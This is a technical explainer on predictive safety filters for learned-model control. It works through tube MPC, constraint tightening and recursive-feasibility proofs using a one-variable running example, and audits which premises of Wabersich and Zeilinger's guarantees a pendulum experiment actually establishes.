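# Model-error assumptions behind the guarantees of learned-model safety filters

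## What a safety filter promises and on what conditions

A safety filter is a module between a controller and the machine it controls. The filter passes a proposed action if it can show that the action preserves safety, and otherwise changes the action. It works the same way whether the controller is a neural network trained by trial and error, a conventional regulator or a person with a joystick. Engineers add safety filters because learned controllers often perform well but rarely come with any assurance of safety. The filter's assurance comes from a model of the machine. If that model is learned from data, the assurance is only as strong as what engineers can establish about the model's error.

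*Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives the example of a car on a winding road. For a fraction of a second, the steering angle does not match the bend. The car is still on the road, but its position, speed and heading may already be such that no steering can keep it there. A safety filter checks the steering command before it reaches the wheels. If the car could still stay on the road after the command, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the command closest to the driver's that would still allow the car to stay on the road.

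### The parts of a predictive filter

The *state* is the list of numbers that is enough to predict how a system will behave. For a car, these are its position, heading, speed and rate of turn. The *action* is what the controller can set at each time step, here the steering angle and the throttle. *Constraints* are limits on the state and action, such as the edges of the road and the maximum steering angle. A state can satisfy every constraint and still be unsafe. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

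A *dynamics model* is a function f that predicts the next state x⁺ from the present state x and action u, as x⁺ = f(x, u). Engineers derive such models from physics, fit them to recorded data, or add a learned correction to a physical model. *Model error* is the difference between the real next state and the predicted one.

*Model predictive control* (MPC) plans with this function. At each step it searches for a good sequence of actions over a finite horizon of N steps, applies only the first, measures the new state and plans again. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used it since the 1980s. It is attractive for safety because it computes what it needs during operation. The main exact alternative, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, computes in advance every state from which the system can stay safe, and Hsu and colleagues put its practical limit at about six continuous state variables.

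Ordinary MPC plans in order to do a task well. A predictive safety filter looks for a *backup plan*, a sequence of actions that would keep the system within its constraints if the controller's later proposals were all useless. With u_des for the proposed action, and X and U for the permitted states and actions, it solves this problem at every step:

minimise ‖u_des − u₀‖ over u₀, …, u_N₋₁

subject to x₀ = the measured state, xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), xᵢ ∈ X and uᵢ ∈ U for i = 0, …, N−1, and x_N ∈ S.

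If some backup plan begins with u_des, the minimum is zero and the filter lets the proposed action through. Otherwise the filter applies the action closest to u_des that does begin a backup plan. The system rarely follows a backup plan to its end, because the filter receives a new proposal and computes a new plan at each step.

S is the *terminal set*, where every plan must end. A plan of N steps doesn't guarantee safety at step N + 1, so the system must be able to stay safe indefinitely once it reaches S. The terminal set must therefore lie within the constraints and be *invariant*, meaning that permitted actions can keep the system in it forever. A single resting point qualifies, as does the set of all collision-free positions of a robot standing still in a static room, though Hsu and colleagues note that a robot that never does anything may not satisfy customers. Even such a restrictive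 set is useful, because a longer horizon lets the system move further from S and still get back. In an inverted-pendulum example, Wabersich and colleagues show that the region with a valid plan grows as the horizon lengthens from 2 steps to 5 and 20.

*Recursive feasibility* means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. Suppose the filter found the plan u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁ and applied u₀. If the model is exact, the system is now at the predicted x₁, and the remaining actions still lead from there into S. Because S is invariant, some permitted action then keeps the state in S for one more step. Adding that action to the end of the remaining ones gives a new N-step plan, and the same argument applies at every later step.

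The proof depends on the system being at the predicted x₁. If the model is imperfect, the rest of the old plan starts from the wrong state and may break a constraint or miss S. Designers repair the proof by *constraint tightening*, which means planning against stricter limits than the real ones. A standard way to calculate how much stricter is tube MPC, which surrounds the plan with a region meant to contain the real trajectory.

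### The premises

The guarantee is therefore conditional. If its premises hold and the first planning problem has a solution, then the state and action satisfy their constraints at all later times. The original theorem for learned models, in Wabersich and Zeilinger's *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), has the same form, with a probability attached. The proof shows that the constraints are satisfied if the premises hold, but whoever deploys the filter must establish that they do. Hsu and colleagues answer the complaint that such guarantees promise "absolute safety" by saying that a guarantee states the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified class of failure, much as a self-driving car has an *operational design domain*, the roads, weather and traffic for which its makers designed it.

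Someone auditing a filter built on a learned model will usually have to check six premises:

- The model error stays within a stated bound, at every state and action that the system visits or the plans pass through.
- The disturbance set is right. This is the set in which all model error and outside disturbance (wind, wear, a change of load) is assumed to lie at every step. Some such set always exists, as Hsu and colleagues point out, because one can let the "disturbance" be the whole next state. The real question is whether a set small enough to plan with contains what actually happens.
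- The terminal set is invariant for the real system. Invariance under the model is easier to show and is not enough.
- The real dynamics are regular. Usually this means a known Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function's output changes per unit change of input, or a known RKHS norm, which measures a function's complexity relative to a chosen kernel (a function that scores how alike two inputs are). Without some condition of this sort, no quantity of data limits the error at a point that nobody sampled.
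- The filter has the true state. Wabersich and colleagues assume direct measurements throughout. With an estimated state the plan starts from a wrong x₀, and the estimation error needs its own allowance.
- The solver finds a solution in time. Recursive feasibility shows that a plan exists, which is no help if the optimiser misses it before the next action is due. Wabersich and colleagues call reliable real-time solution the central challenge for these filters.

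Constraints in a discrete-time plan apply only at the sampling instants, so a fast system can cross a limit and return between samples. Converting the model from continuous to discrete time also adds some model error.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that minor deviations from the model assumptions can make a safety filter fail. A disturbance slightly larger than the filter was designed for can push the system into a state where the planning problem has no solution, and the filter then has no certified action to apply.

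### A running example

A system with a single state variable is enough to show these conditions in numbers. The constraints are |x| ≤ 10 and |u| ≤ 4. The designer's model is x⁺ = 1.2x + u, while the real system is x⁺ = 1.3x + u. Both are unstable: with no action, x grows by 20 per cent a step in the model and by 30 per cent in reality. The model error is

(1.3x + u) − (1.2x + u) = 0.1x,

which is at most 1 in size while |x| ≤ 10. Suppose the designer does not know the figure 1.3 but has somehow established that bound. The designer then works with x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, where w may be anything in the disturbance set |w| ≤ 1.

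A filter that ignores the model error w passes any action with |1.2x + u| ≤ 10. At x = 8, the controller proposes u = 0.4. The predicted next state is 9.6 + 0.4 = 10, which is just allowed, but the real system goes to 10.4 + 0.4 = 10.8. A filter that leaves room for w requires |1.2x + u| ≤ 9 instead. It changes the action to −0.6, and the real system goes to 9.8.

An action that meets the stricter limit always exists. In the hardest case, x = 10, choosing u = −4 gives a prediction of 8. The whole interval from −10 to 10 is therefore invariant for every w in the disturbance set, and looking one step ahead is enough in this example. If the actuator could deliver only |u| ≤ 2.5, the state x = 9 would be within its limit, but no correction could keep it there. Under the strongest correction, the real system would go to 9.2, 9.46, 9.80 and then 10.24. Systems like that need the longer horizon.

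### The bound and its domain depend on each other

The guarantee in the example follows by induction, provided that the system starts with |x| ≤ 10. If |x| ≤ 10 at some step, the error at that step is at most 1. The filter keeps |1.2x + u| ≤ 9, so |x| ≤ 10 at the next step. The bounds on the error and the state depend on each other, but the argument is not circular, because each use of the error bound concerns a state already shown to lie inside the domain.

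It also has no fallback if the state leaves the domain where the error bound holds. Suppose an unexpected gust pushes the state to x = 12, where the model error is 1.2. With u = −4, the designer's formula puts the next state between 9.4 and 11.4, but the real one is 11.6. The system still recovers under full correction, though more slowly than the formula allows. From x = 14 it cannot recover, because the real state moves to 14.2 and keeps growing, while the formula gives a next state of at most 13.8. Recovery is impossible above x = 4/0.3, about 13.3, but the model with an error bound of 1 gives a limit of 3/0.2 = 15. Between those values, a designer who applies the bound outside its domain will calculate a recovery that cannot happen.

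This problem is worse for learned models, because they tend to be less accurate farther from their training data. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) define a "trusted domain" around the training points where the error is at most ε, and keep every planned point at least ε inside its edge. (The stricter limit of 9 in the running example works the same way.) They tested this on a simulated two-dimensional system with ε = 0.215. Over 70 random pairs of start and goal, with feedback correcting the course at each step, the real trajectory never strayed more than 0.199 from the plan. Without feedback, errors accumulated and the largest deviation in each run averaged 12.84. In the case they plot, the state drifts out of the domain and diverges. Even with feedback, the average was 8.7 when the planner was not restricted to the domain.

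The value of ε depends in turn on a Lipschitz constant for the model error that must be valid over the whole trusted domain. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) attaches the same condition to its bound. Because of this condition, Knuth and colleagues cannot fix the domain before estimating the constant, so they enlarge the domain in stages and re-estimate the constant each time.

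### Worst-case, probabilistic and measured claims

"The model error is at most 1" can be three different claims, and papers do not always make plain which one they intend.

A worst-case claim covers every disturbance in the stated set, in any order and for all time. It requires a *certified bound*, an error bound proved from stated premises over a stated domain.

A probabilistic claim is that the constraints hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Hsu and colleagues stress that failures can then occur even when every modelling assumption is true. It matters whether the probability covers a single step or a whole run. If the steps are independent, a 99.9 per cent chance of safety at each step leaves about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand steps without a violation. The source of the probability also matters. In the scheme that Wabersich and colleagues describe, data yield an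 error bound that holds everywhere with probability p, so a filter that is safe whenever the bound holds is safe for all time with probability at least p. The uncertainty is about the bound, which is either right or wrong for every run. A value of p = 0.9 therefore does not mean that one run in ten will fail. There may be no failures, or a great many if the bound is wrong.

A measured claim reports what happened in tests. Many practical filters are supported only by claims of this kind. The designer fits a model without any error bound, then shrinks the constraints by a hand-tuned factor until violations stop. Wabersich and colleagues describe a filter of this general kind on a miniature race car. It used an uncorrected model and soft constraints, which the plan may break at a penalty. A human drove normally for four seconds and then steered badly on purpose, and the filter kept the car on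 the track throughout. The test is good evidence about that car on that track, but it does not bound the model error anywhere else.

Turning a measurement into a bound requires assumptions. Suppose an engineer tests the model of the running example thoroughly over |x| ≤ 5 and finds a largest error of 0.5. As a bound for the whole range, 0.5 is too small by a factor of two. A filter using it would accept u = −2.5 at x = 10, calculating that the state would reach at most 10, but the real system would reach 10.5. If the engineer also knows that the error changes by no more than 0.1 per unit of x, then the error at x = 10 is at most 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1, and this bound is certified. If the 0.1 is an estimate with a 95 per cent chance of being large enough, the result is a probabilistic bound at 95 per cent.

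## How robust and tube MPC turn an error bound into a safety margin

A certified bound of 1 on the model error limits the error of a one-step prediction, but errors accumulate over a longer plan. In the running example, let z be the state that the model predicts for a planned sequence of actions, and let e = x − z be the deviation of the real state from it. The real system follows x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w and the prediction follows z⁺ = 1.2z + u, so e⁺ = 1.2e + w. With |w| ≤ 1, the deviation can reach 1 after one step, 2.2 after two, 3.64 after three and 12.9 after seven. The limit on the state is 10, so a designer who leaves room for the full deviation cannot plan seven steps ahead.

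The calculation is needlessly pessimistic because it treats the actions as fixed in advance, whereas the controller measures the state at every step and can correct a deviation before it grows. *Robust MPC*, which is predictive control that satisfies its constraints for every disturbance in a stated set, would ideally choose a rule for reacting to each possible state. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, call finding such a rule "usually prohibitively difficult". The usual compromise is tube MPC, which plans one trajectory with the model and adds a simple feedback rule that pulls the real state back towards the plan. The real trajectory then stays inside a tube of known width.

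Zanon and Gros (2021), in *On the Similarity Between Two Popular Tube MPC Formulations*, trace most later variants of tube MPC to two lines of work that began in 2001. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa published one. Mayne and Langson started the other, which took its standard form in Mayne, Seron and Raković's *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (2005). The construction below follows the 2005 paper.

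### Building the tube

For a linear model x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w with known matrices A and B, the designer works through five steps before the system runs.

1. Choose the disturbance set W. It must contain the gap between the real next state and Ax + Bu at every permitted state and action.
2. Choose a feedback matrix K. The applied action is u = v + K(x − z), where v is the planned action, so the deviation follows e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w. K must make deviations die out when w is zero.
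3. Compute an error set S that the deviation can never leave: if e is in S and w is in W, then (A + BK)e + w is in S. The smallest such set is the infinite sum W ⊕ (A + BK)W ⊕ (A + BK)²W ⊕ …, where ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other.
4. Tighten the constraints. The planned state must lie in X ⊖ S, the set of points that remain in X whichever element of S one adds to them. The planned action must lie in U ⊖ KS, which keeps some of the actuator's range free for the feedback.
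5. Choose a terminal set Z_f inside the tightened constraints, in which the model can stay forever using permitted planned actions.

During operation, the optimiser looks for a plan that meets the tightened constraints and ends in Z_f. The plan may start at any z₀ for which x − z₀ lies in S, not only at the measured state x.

In the running example, W is the interval from −1 to 1. With a feedback gain of 0.7, the action is u = v − 0.7(x − z), and the deviation follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w. Each step halves the existing deviation and adds at most 1, so the deviation cannot exceed 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The tube therefore has radius 2, and the plan must satisfy |z| ≤ 8. The feedback may need up to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 of the input, which leaves |v| ≤ 2.6 for the plan. The whole interval |z| ≤ 8 can serve as the terminal set, because the strongest planned action moves z from 8 to 9.6 − 2.6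 = 7.

Suppose the plan holds z at 8, which takes v = −1.6. The applied action is then −1.6 − 0.7(x − 8) = 4 − 0.7x. The real system, whose coefficient is 1.3, follows

x⁺ = 1.3x + 4 − 0.7x = 0.6x + 4.

Starting at 8, the state moves to 8.8, 9.28, 9.57 and 9.74, and approaches 10 without crossing it. The margin of 2 is exactly enough here. If the real coefficient were 1.31, the error at x = 10 would be 1.1 and the state would settle at about 10.26.

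A gain of 1.2 would suit this system better, though 0.7 makes the accumulation easier to see. The higher gain would cancel each deviation in one step, shrinking the tube to radius 1 and the input reserve to 1.2. With several states and few actuators, one-step cancellation is generally impossible, and a narrower tube often requires more input. Raković and Mayne therefore compute the feedback by optimisation. Their feedback fully cancels each disturbance within a fixed number of steps, which makes the infinite sum finite, and it minimises a weighted sum of the fractions of the state and input limits that the tube uses. In their example, a two-state system with disturbances of up to 0.5 in each coordinate, the feedback they report implies a tube that uses half of each state limit and about 37 per cent of the input limit.

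With an ordinary linear feedback, the sum in step 3 usually has infinitely many terms, so designers approximate it. The approximation must overestimate the sum. In the running example, stopping after five terms gives a radius of 1.9375, but a deviation of that size can grow to 1.96875 at the next step. An auditor can catch this error by checking the invariance condition directly.

### The shifted-plan proof

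With the tube, the recursive-feasibility argument of the previous section no longer needs an exact model. Suppose the filter has a valid plan z₀, …, z_N with actions v₀, …, v_N₋₁, that x − z₀ lies in S, and that the filter applies u = v₀ + K(x − z₀).

1. The real next state is x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, with w in W. *Premises: the model error bound and the disturbance set hold at this state and action, and the measurement of x is exact.*
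2. The model gives z₁ = Az₀ + Bv₀. Subtracting, x⁺ − z₁ = (A + BK)(x − z₀) + w, which lies in S. *Premise: S really is invariant for W.*
3. The rest of the old plan, from z₁ to z_N, still meets the tightened constraints, because those constraints do not change from step to step. *No new premise.*
4. From z_N, some permitted planned action leads to another point of Z_f. Adding it to the end gives a complete N-step plan. *Premise: Z_f is invariant under the model and lies inside the tightened constraints.*
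5. A valid plan therefore exists at x⁺, and the filter finds one or uses this one. *Premise: the solver delivers in time, or the software has stored the old plan.*
6. The real state is z₁ plus an element of S, so it lies in X. The next applied action is a planned action plus an element of KS, so it lies in U. *No new premise: this is what the tightening was for.*

The same six lines apply at every later step, provided the first problem had a solution. The regularity of the real dynamics, one of the premises listed in the previous section, is used in whatever earlier argument established W, not in these lines.

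Line 4 mentions only the model, but Raković and Mayne prove that the two invariant sets together are enough to make the terminal set invariant for the real system. If the model can stay in Z_f and deviations cannot leave S, the real system can stay in Z_f ⊕ S. In the running example, widening the interval from −8 to 8 by 2 on each side gives the interval from −10 to 10 that the one-step filter used. The result still depends on W covering the error throughout that region, including near its edges.

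If w falls outside W, line 2 fails and the optimiser may find no valid plan. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under large disturbances* (Kohler and Zeilinger, 2022) keeps the problem solvable by letting the plan start further from the measured state at a penalty.

Parsi, Bartos and colleagues (2023) point out in *Once upon a time step* that recursive feasibility almost implies safety by itself. Any solution must satisfy the constraints at the present step, so if a solution exists at every step, the system never violates them. They also distinguish ordinary recursive feasibility, which concerns the optimal action, from a strong form that holds for the first action of any valid plan. The proof above establishes the strong form because it never uses optimality. If a filter's solver stops early with a valid but suboptimal plan, the filter therefore changes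 the proposed action more than necessary but does not endanger the system.

### Tubes inside a safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, turn this controller into a filter by giving it the objective described in the previous section, with v₀ + K(x − z₀) as the action to keep close to the proposal. They also relax the terminal condition, requiring only that some known controller can keep the system within its constraints from any state in the terminal set, even if the system temporarily leaves that set. The planning problem can then lose its solution, so line 5 no longer follows. When that happens, the filter applies the remaining actions of the last valid plan, with the feedback still acting, and switches to the known controller when the plan runs out. The tube argument covers this whole period because the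 feedback keeps the deviation inside S whether or not the filter replans.

In the 2005 construction, the margin is the same at every step of the plan. The version by Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa starts the plan at the measured state and lets the margin grow. In the running example, the growing margin is 0 now, 1 after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, and it approaches 2. Zanon and Gros prove that every plan allowed by the constant margin has a counterpart under the growing margin, but the reverse is not true. At x = 5, a filter with the constant margin allows actions up to 2.25, while one with the growing margin allows actions up to 3. The constant margin reserves 1.4 of the input from the start, before any deviation has occurred. In Zanon and Gros's own two-state example, the growing-margin controller begins with the strongest permitted action, which the constant-margin controller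 cannot use. They stress that the two schemes choose the same action in most cases. Both are safe under the same disturbance bound, so for a filter the difference is how often it intervenes.

### Nonlinear systems

Steps 2 and 3 rely on linearity. In a nonlinear system the deviation follows e⁺ = f(x, u) − f(z, v) + w, which depends on the positions of x and z as well as the distance between them, so a feedback that shrinks deviations in one region may enlarge them in another. Three approaches to this problem differ mainly in what the designer must know beforehand.

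**Growing tubes.** The simplest approach uses a Lipschitz constant L of the model, so that a deviation grows at most L-fold per step before any new disturbance. Shaw Cortez, Drgona and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust, Efficient Predictive Safety Filter*, describe the safe region as the states where a function b is at least zero. At step i of the plan their filter requires

b(zᵢ) ≥ L_b · D · (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁱ⁻¹),

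where D bounds the disturbance and L_b is the Lipschitz constant of b. In the running example L is 1.2, which gives the margins of 1, 2.2 and 3.64 from the start of this section. The formula takes no account of feedback, so the margin grows exponentially whenever L exceeds 1. The designer needs D over all safe states and permitted actions, L over a region containing all the safe states, and Lipschitz constants for the constraint and terminal functions over a somewhat larger region, because a disturbance could carry a prediction outside the safe one. The filter also needs a terminal function from whose safe region the system can always continue.

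**Contraction.** Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues, in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, assume that some feedback shrinks the distance between the real and planned states by a factor ρ < 1 at every step, when the designer measures distance with a suitable function. The tube size s then follows s⁺ = ρs + w̄, where w̄ bounds the disturbance in the same measure. After i steps the tube size is w̄(1 − ρⁱ)/(1 − ρ), which levels off as the linear tube does. With ρ = 0.5 and w̄ = 1, it gives the running example's 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The planner does not need the distance function or the feedback in explicit form. It needs ρ, the size of the region where contraction holds, and the margin each constraint requires per unit of tube size. The guarantee depends on these values, which are hard to establish. If the assumed ρ is too small,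 the tube is too narrow at every step after the first.

In a simulation of a quadrotor with ten state variables and a planning step of 0.3 seconds, the growing tube, computed with a Lipschitz constant of 1.8, exceeded the entire constraint set from the third step on. Planning ten steps that way would have required assuming disturbances 99 per cent smaller. Contraction at ρ = 0.944 gave a usable tube over the same ten steps, with the same amount of online computation as ordinary MPC. The simulation enforced the constraints only at the sampling instants.

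**Disturbance feedback with an explicit linearization error.** In *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback*, Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger (2025) optimise the feedback together with the trajectory at each step, rather than fixing the feedback in advance. Their optimiser chooses a trajectory with the full nonlinear model, linearizes the model along it, and at the same time chooses how later actions will respond to each earlier disturbance. For linear dynamics that change along the plan, this describes the set of reachable states exactly. For nonlinear dynamics, they use the model's curvature to bound the remaining linearization error. If the real state and action stay within τ of the planned ones, the error in component i is at most μᵢτ², where μᵢ is half the largest second derivative in any direction, suitably scaled, over the constraint set. Adding a term 0.05x² to the running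 example's model would make μ equal to 0.05. A deviation of 2 would then cause a linearization error of at most 0.2, and a deviation of 1 at most 0.05.

The tube's width and the linearization error depend on each other, so the scheme makes τ, a bound on the tube's width, a variable of the optimisation and constrains the tube to fit within it. The shifted-plan proof also needs a change, because restarting the nominal trajectory from the measured state would change the linearization, and the old feedback would no longer match it. Leeman and colleagues instead keep the old nominal trajectory, shifted by one step, and carry the observed deviation in a separate auxiliary trajectory. The old plan had already allowed for a deviation of that size, so the new tube lies inside the old one.

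The theorem requires twice-differentiable dynamics, a valid curvature bound over the whole constraint set, a bound on the outside disturbance and a robustly invariant terminal set. The published demonstrations do not establish all of these. For a cart balancing a pole, the researchers estimated the curvature bound by sampling, which can miss the true maximum. For a simulated rocket landing with 17 states, they set the curvature to zero and dropped the terminal constraints to simplify the implementation, which they acknowledge relaxes some of the guarantees. The theorem does not cover this simplified controller. In the simulation, it landed the rocket within its limits with about 20 milliseconds of computation per step, while a soft-constrained controller significantly violated safety limits.

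| Method | What the designer must supply | How the margin behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Linear tube MPC (Mayne, Seron and Raković) | W over all permitted states and actions; a stabilising K; S; a terminal set | Constant, or growing to a limit |
| Lipschitz tube (Shaw Cortez and colleagues) | Disturbance bound; Lipschitz constants of the model, constraints and terminal function; a terminal function | Grows exponentially if L > 1 |
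| Contraction (Köhler and colleagues) | Contraction rate and its region; disturbance bound; margin per constraint; a terminal set | Levels off if the disturbance bound is constant |
| Disturbance feedback (Leeman and colleagues) | Curvature bound; disturbance bound; a terminal set | Optimised at each step |

### What an arbitrary disturbance leaves out

All these methods can treat model error as a disturbance that takes any value in W at any step. This is sound because the proof covers every sequence of values in W, and the real error is one such sequence. Wabersich and Zeilinger note that a linear model with a disturbance set can represent a nonlinear system that changes over time, provided the mismatch lies in W for all permitted states and actions.

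The drawback is that the plan guards against errors that cannot happen. In the running example the error is 0.1x, which is zero at x = 0 and otherwise pushes the state away from the origin. The set |w| ≤ 1 leaves out both facts. A plan that holds z at 0 still has a tube of radius 2, although the real system under the same feedback follows x⁺ = 0.6x and converges to 0.

A *parametric* or multiplicative uncertainty set keeps more of the structure. Here the designer would write x⁺ = (1.2 + θ)x + u with |θ| ≤ 0.1, so that the error scales with the state. The real state is at most |z| + s in size, so the tube follows

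s⁺ = 0.5s + 0.1(|z| + s) = 0.6s + 0.1|z|.

If the plan holds z constant, s settles at |z|/4, which is 2 at z = 8, as before, but 1 at z = 4 and 0 at the origin. The limit |z| ≤ 8 stays the same because the worst-case error can actually occur there. At smaller |z|, the plan has more room and the feedback needs less of the input. The calculation works only because the feedback shrinks deviations faster than the unknown parameter can enlarge them (0.5 + 0.1 < 1).

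A disturbance bound that depends on the state and action can be much less conservative than a constant one. In a second quadrotor test, Köhler and colleagues let two parameters vary by 10 per cent and computed the bound from the planned state and action. The planner avoided steep angles and strong commands, where those parameters matter most. To use a constant bound with the same terminal set, they would have had to cut either the parameter uncertainty or the permitted angles and inputs by 85 per cent. Their method took about 4.5 times as long to compute as ordinary MPC. When computing the tube, they treated the state and action as constant within each sampling interval, which they acknowledge is an approximation.

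Parsi and colleagues use both kinds of set together. One contains an unknown matrix that multiplies a combination of the state, action and disturbance. This set is the convex hull of a finite list of matrices, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them all. The other is an additive set that covers outside disturbances. They calculate all the constraint tightenings offline, allowing only for what can happen in the next step. In their simulations, this cut online computing time by an order of magnitude compared with state-of-the-art methods. Their approach still discards some structure because it lets the unknown matrix change at every step, so a constant parameter gets the same margin as one that jumps between its extremes.

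Parametric sets also require the designer to know the form of the error as well as its size. If the running example's real system also contained a small constant push, no value of θ would reproduce it at x = 0, so the parametric tube would have zero width there and would not cover the push. The additive set would cover it as long as the total error stayed within 1. A neural network fitted to data rarely has a short list of physical parameters to bound, so a bound on the size of the error that varies with the state and action is often the most structure a designer can hope to establish.

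## Which premises a learned-model safety filter adds

A predictive safety filter can constrain its plans with an error bound that is learned from data and varies with the state and action. Wabersich and Zeilinger proved a guarantee for this approach in their 2018 paper, *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. They later revised it as *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, and *Automatica* published it under that title in 2021. The main result is Theorem 4.6 in the preprints of both versions, but the revised theorem has an extra condition, so a design document that cites only the theorem number leaves its premises unclear.

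The theorem concerns a system x⁺ = f(x, u; θ), where the designer knows f but not the parameters θ. The filter plans with the mean of a probability distribution over θ learned from data. The model error is the difference between f evaluated at the true parameters and f evaluated at that mean. The system is otherwise deterministic, so wind and other outside disturbances must be accounted for separately.

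### The algorithm

The filter solves the N-step planning problem from the first section with tightened limits and a tightened terminal set. It also restricts the plan to states and actions where the learned error bound is small enough. Three cases can then arise.

1. If such a plan exists, the filter applies its first action.
2. If none exists, the filter plans again with a shorter horizon, using N − 1 steps at the first failure, N − 2 at the second failure in a row, and so on.
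3. At the Nth failure in a row, the system has reached the terminal set, and a known controller takes over.

The filter uses a shorter horizon because, under the relaxed terminal condition described in the previous section, it can lose its full-length plan even if the model is exact.

With an imperfect model, the shorter plan exists only because of the tightening. At step i of the plan, every limit shrinks by the fraction

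ε_i = ε(1 − √ρ^i)/(1 − √ρ).

Here √ρ is the factor by which some feedback rule shrinks deviations at each step (ρ applies to squared distances), and the designer chooses ε. Suppose model error pushes the state slightly off the plan. Under the feedback rule, the deviation would shrink to about √ρ^i of its initial size after i more steps. The old plan met the limit for step i + 1, while the new plan only has to meet the looser limit for step i. The fractions for these two steps differ by ε√ρ^i, so the gap between the limits shrinks at the same rate as the deviation. A deviation that is within the gap at the start therefore stays within it at every later step. As in the contraction approach, the filter never computes the feedback rule.

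In the running example, a feedback gain of 0.7 halves each deviation, so √ρ = 0.5. A model error of 1 is a tenth of the state limit, and the correction of 0.7 is 0.175 of the input limit, so ε must be at least 0.175. With ε = 0.175, the formula shrinks the limits by fractions of 0.175, 0.263 and 0.306, which approach 0.35. The input limit falls towards 2.6, as it did with the constant tube. The state limit falls towards 6.5 rather than 8, because the formula shrinks every limit by the same fraction.

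### The premises one by one

**A safe terminal set.** The theorem assumes that a terminal set is already available, along with a controller that keeps the real system safe when it starts in that set. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest using regions around stable resting points, or sets chosen from expert knowledge of the system.

**Local incremental stabilizability** is the contraction condition from the previous section. It concerns the model with its mean parameters, so a designer can check it by calculation. Wabersich and Zeilinger give a sufficient test, which requires that the linearized model be stabilizable at every permitted state and action, and that the associated distance function not change too quickly along a trajectory. They warn that the test may be too strict for systems whose linearization changes quickly.

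**A confidence map that contains the error.** The map assigns to each state and action a set of possible model errors. With probability at least p, the real error must lie in its set at every state, action and time at once. Computing a 95 per cent interval separately at each point does not satisfy this, because the probability that all the intervals contain the error is generally lower. One valid construction starts from a region that contains θ with probability p and collects the errors that any θ in the region would cause, which assumes that the formula f is correct. Another uses a Gaussian process and a known bound on the RKHS norm, and assumes that this bound is correct.

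**A confidence map that changes gradually.** A replanned trajectory passes near the old one but not through the same points, so a small error bound at the old points must imply nearly as small a bound at the new ones. The 2018 theorem requires only that the map have some Lipschitz constant. The revised theorem requires that constant to be at most cε, where c depends mainly on the feedback. In the revised proof, allowing less model error keeps the replanned trajectory closer to the old one but reduces the permitted variation in the bound in the same proportion, so no reduction in the admissible error can compensate for a map that is too steep.

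In the running example, the error bound 0.1|x| has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1. The formula in the revised proof allows a constant of at most ε/1.7, which is about 0.103 when ε = 0.175, so the bound just passes. A bound with a constant of 0.12 would need ε to be at least 0.204, which would make the limits stricter throughout the plan.

### A small enough error exists, but how small?

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, for each choice of tightening, there is an admissible error small enough for the filter to be safe. The revised version also requires the map to be gradual enough. The theorem does not give the value of this error. The 2018 proof takes the smallest of five bounds, which come from the region where contraction holds, the state limits, the input limits, the terminal set and the confidence map. Someone who knew all the constants could calculate the value, as in the running example.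 Wabersich and Zeilinger acknowledge that the exact values may be difficult to compute in the general case, and they offer tuning guidelines instead.

Setting a very small admissible error as a precaution confines plans to states and actions where the model is already very accurate. If that region is too small, no plan exists from the initial state, so the guarantee never applies.

### The pendulum test

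Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the 2018 filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing from hanging (0°) to upright (180°). The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly. The angle had to stay between −60° and 185°, which left only 5° for overshoot. The learning policy pushed one way and then the other, searching for the best moment to switch. With ρ = 0.99, ε = 0.02 and a horizon of 20 steps, the limits at the end of each plan were 38 per cent tighter than the real ones. After 8 episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, the pendulum reached the upright position without violating any constraints, whereas the same policy did violate them without the filter.

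The test shows that the filter can work with very little data. It leaves most of the theorem's premises unproved.

The premise that the terminal set is safe is the best supported. The set contains states in which the pendulum is within 30° of hanging and moving slower than 30° per second, with the motor off. Wabersich and Zeilinger don't prove that it is safe, but an energy calculation with their values shows that a pendulum released there swings no further than about 31°. This calculation requires the ratio of gravity to length, which the learner does not have.

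They chose the tightening by Monte Carlo sampling. Their procedure draws starting states and parameters at random, simulates the filtered system, and reduces the admissible error until every simulation meets the tightened limits. The parameters come from the fitted distribution, so these simulations cannot reveal errors that the fitted model cannot represent. Their choice of ρ = 0.99 is cautious, since a value near 1 means slow contraction, but they report no check of the stabilizability condition.

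The confidence map is even weaker. It is a box whose half-widths are the standard deviations of the predicted angle and speed, and the filter requires their sum to stay below 0.02. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the box contains the error at any one point only about 47 per cent of the time. The theorem requires the box to contain the error at all points simultaneously, and Wabersich and Zeilinger state no probability for this test.

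The box also leaves out the error caused by the model's polynomial form. The real dynamics contain sin α, where α is the angle, but the fitted model uses α, α³ and α⁵. Even the best polynomial of that form over a full circle mispredicts the speed by up to about 0.007 radians per second at each step, a third of the admissible error. The regression's standard deviations are calculated as if that form were correct, so they don't include this error.

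Finally, they refitted the model after every episode, which produced a new confidence map each time. If each of eight maps is valid with probability 0.95, the union bound guarantees only that all eight are valid with probability at least 0.6.

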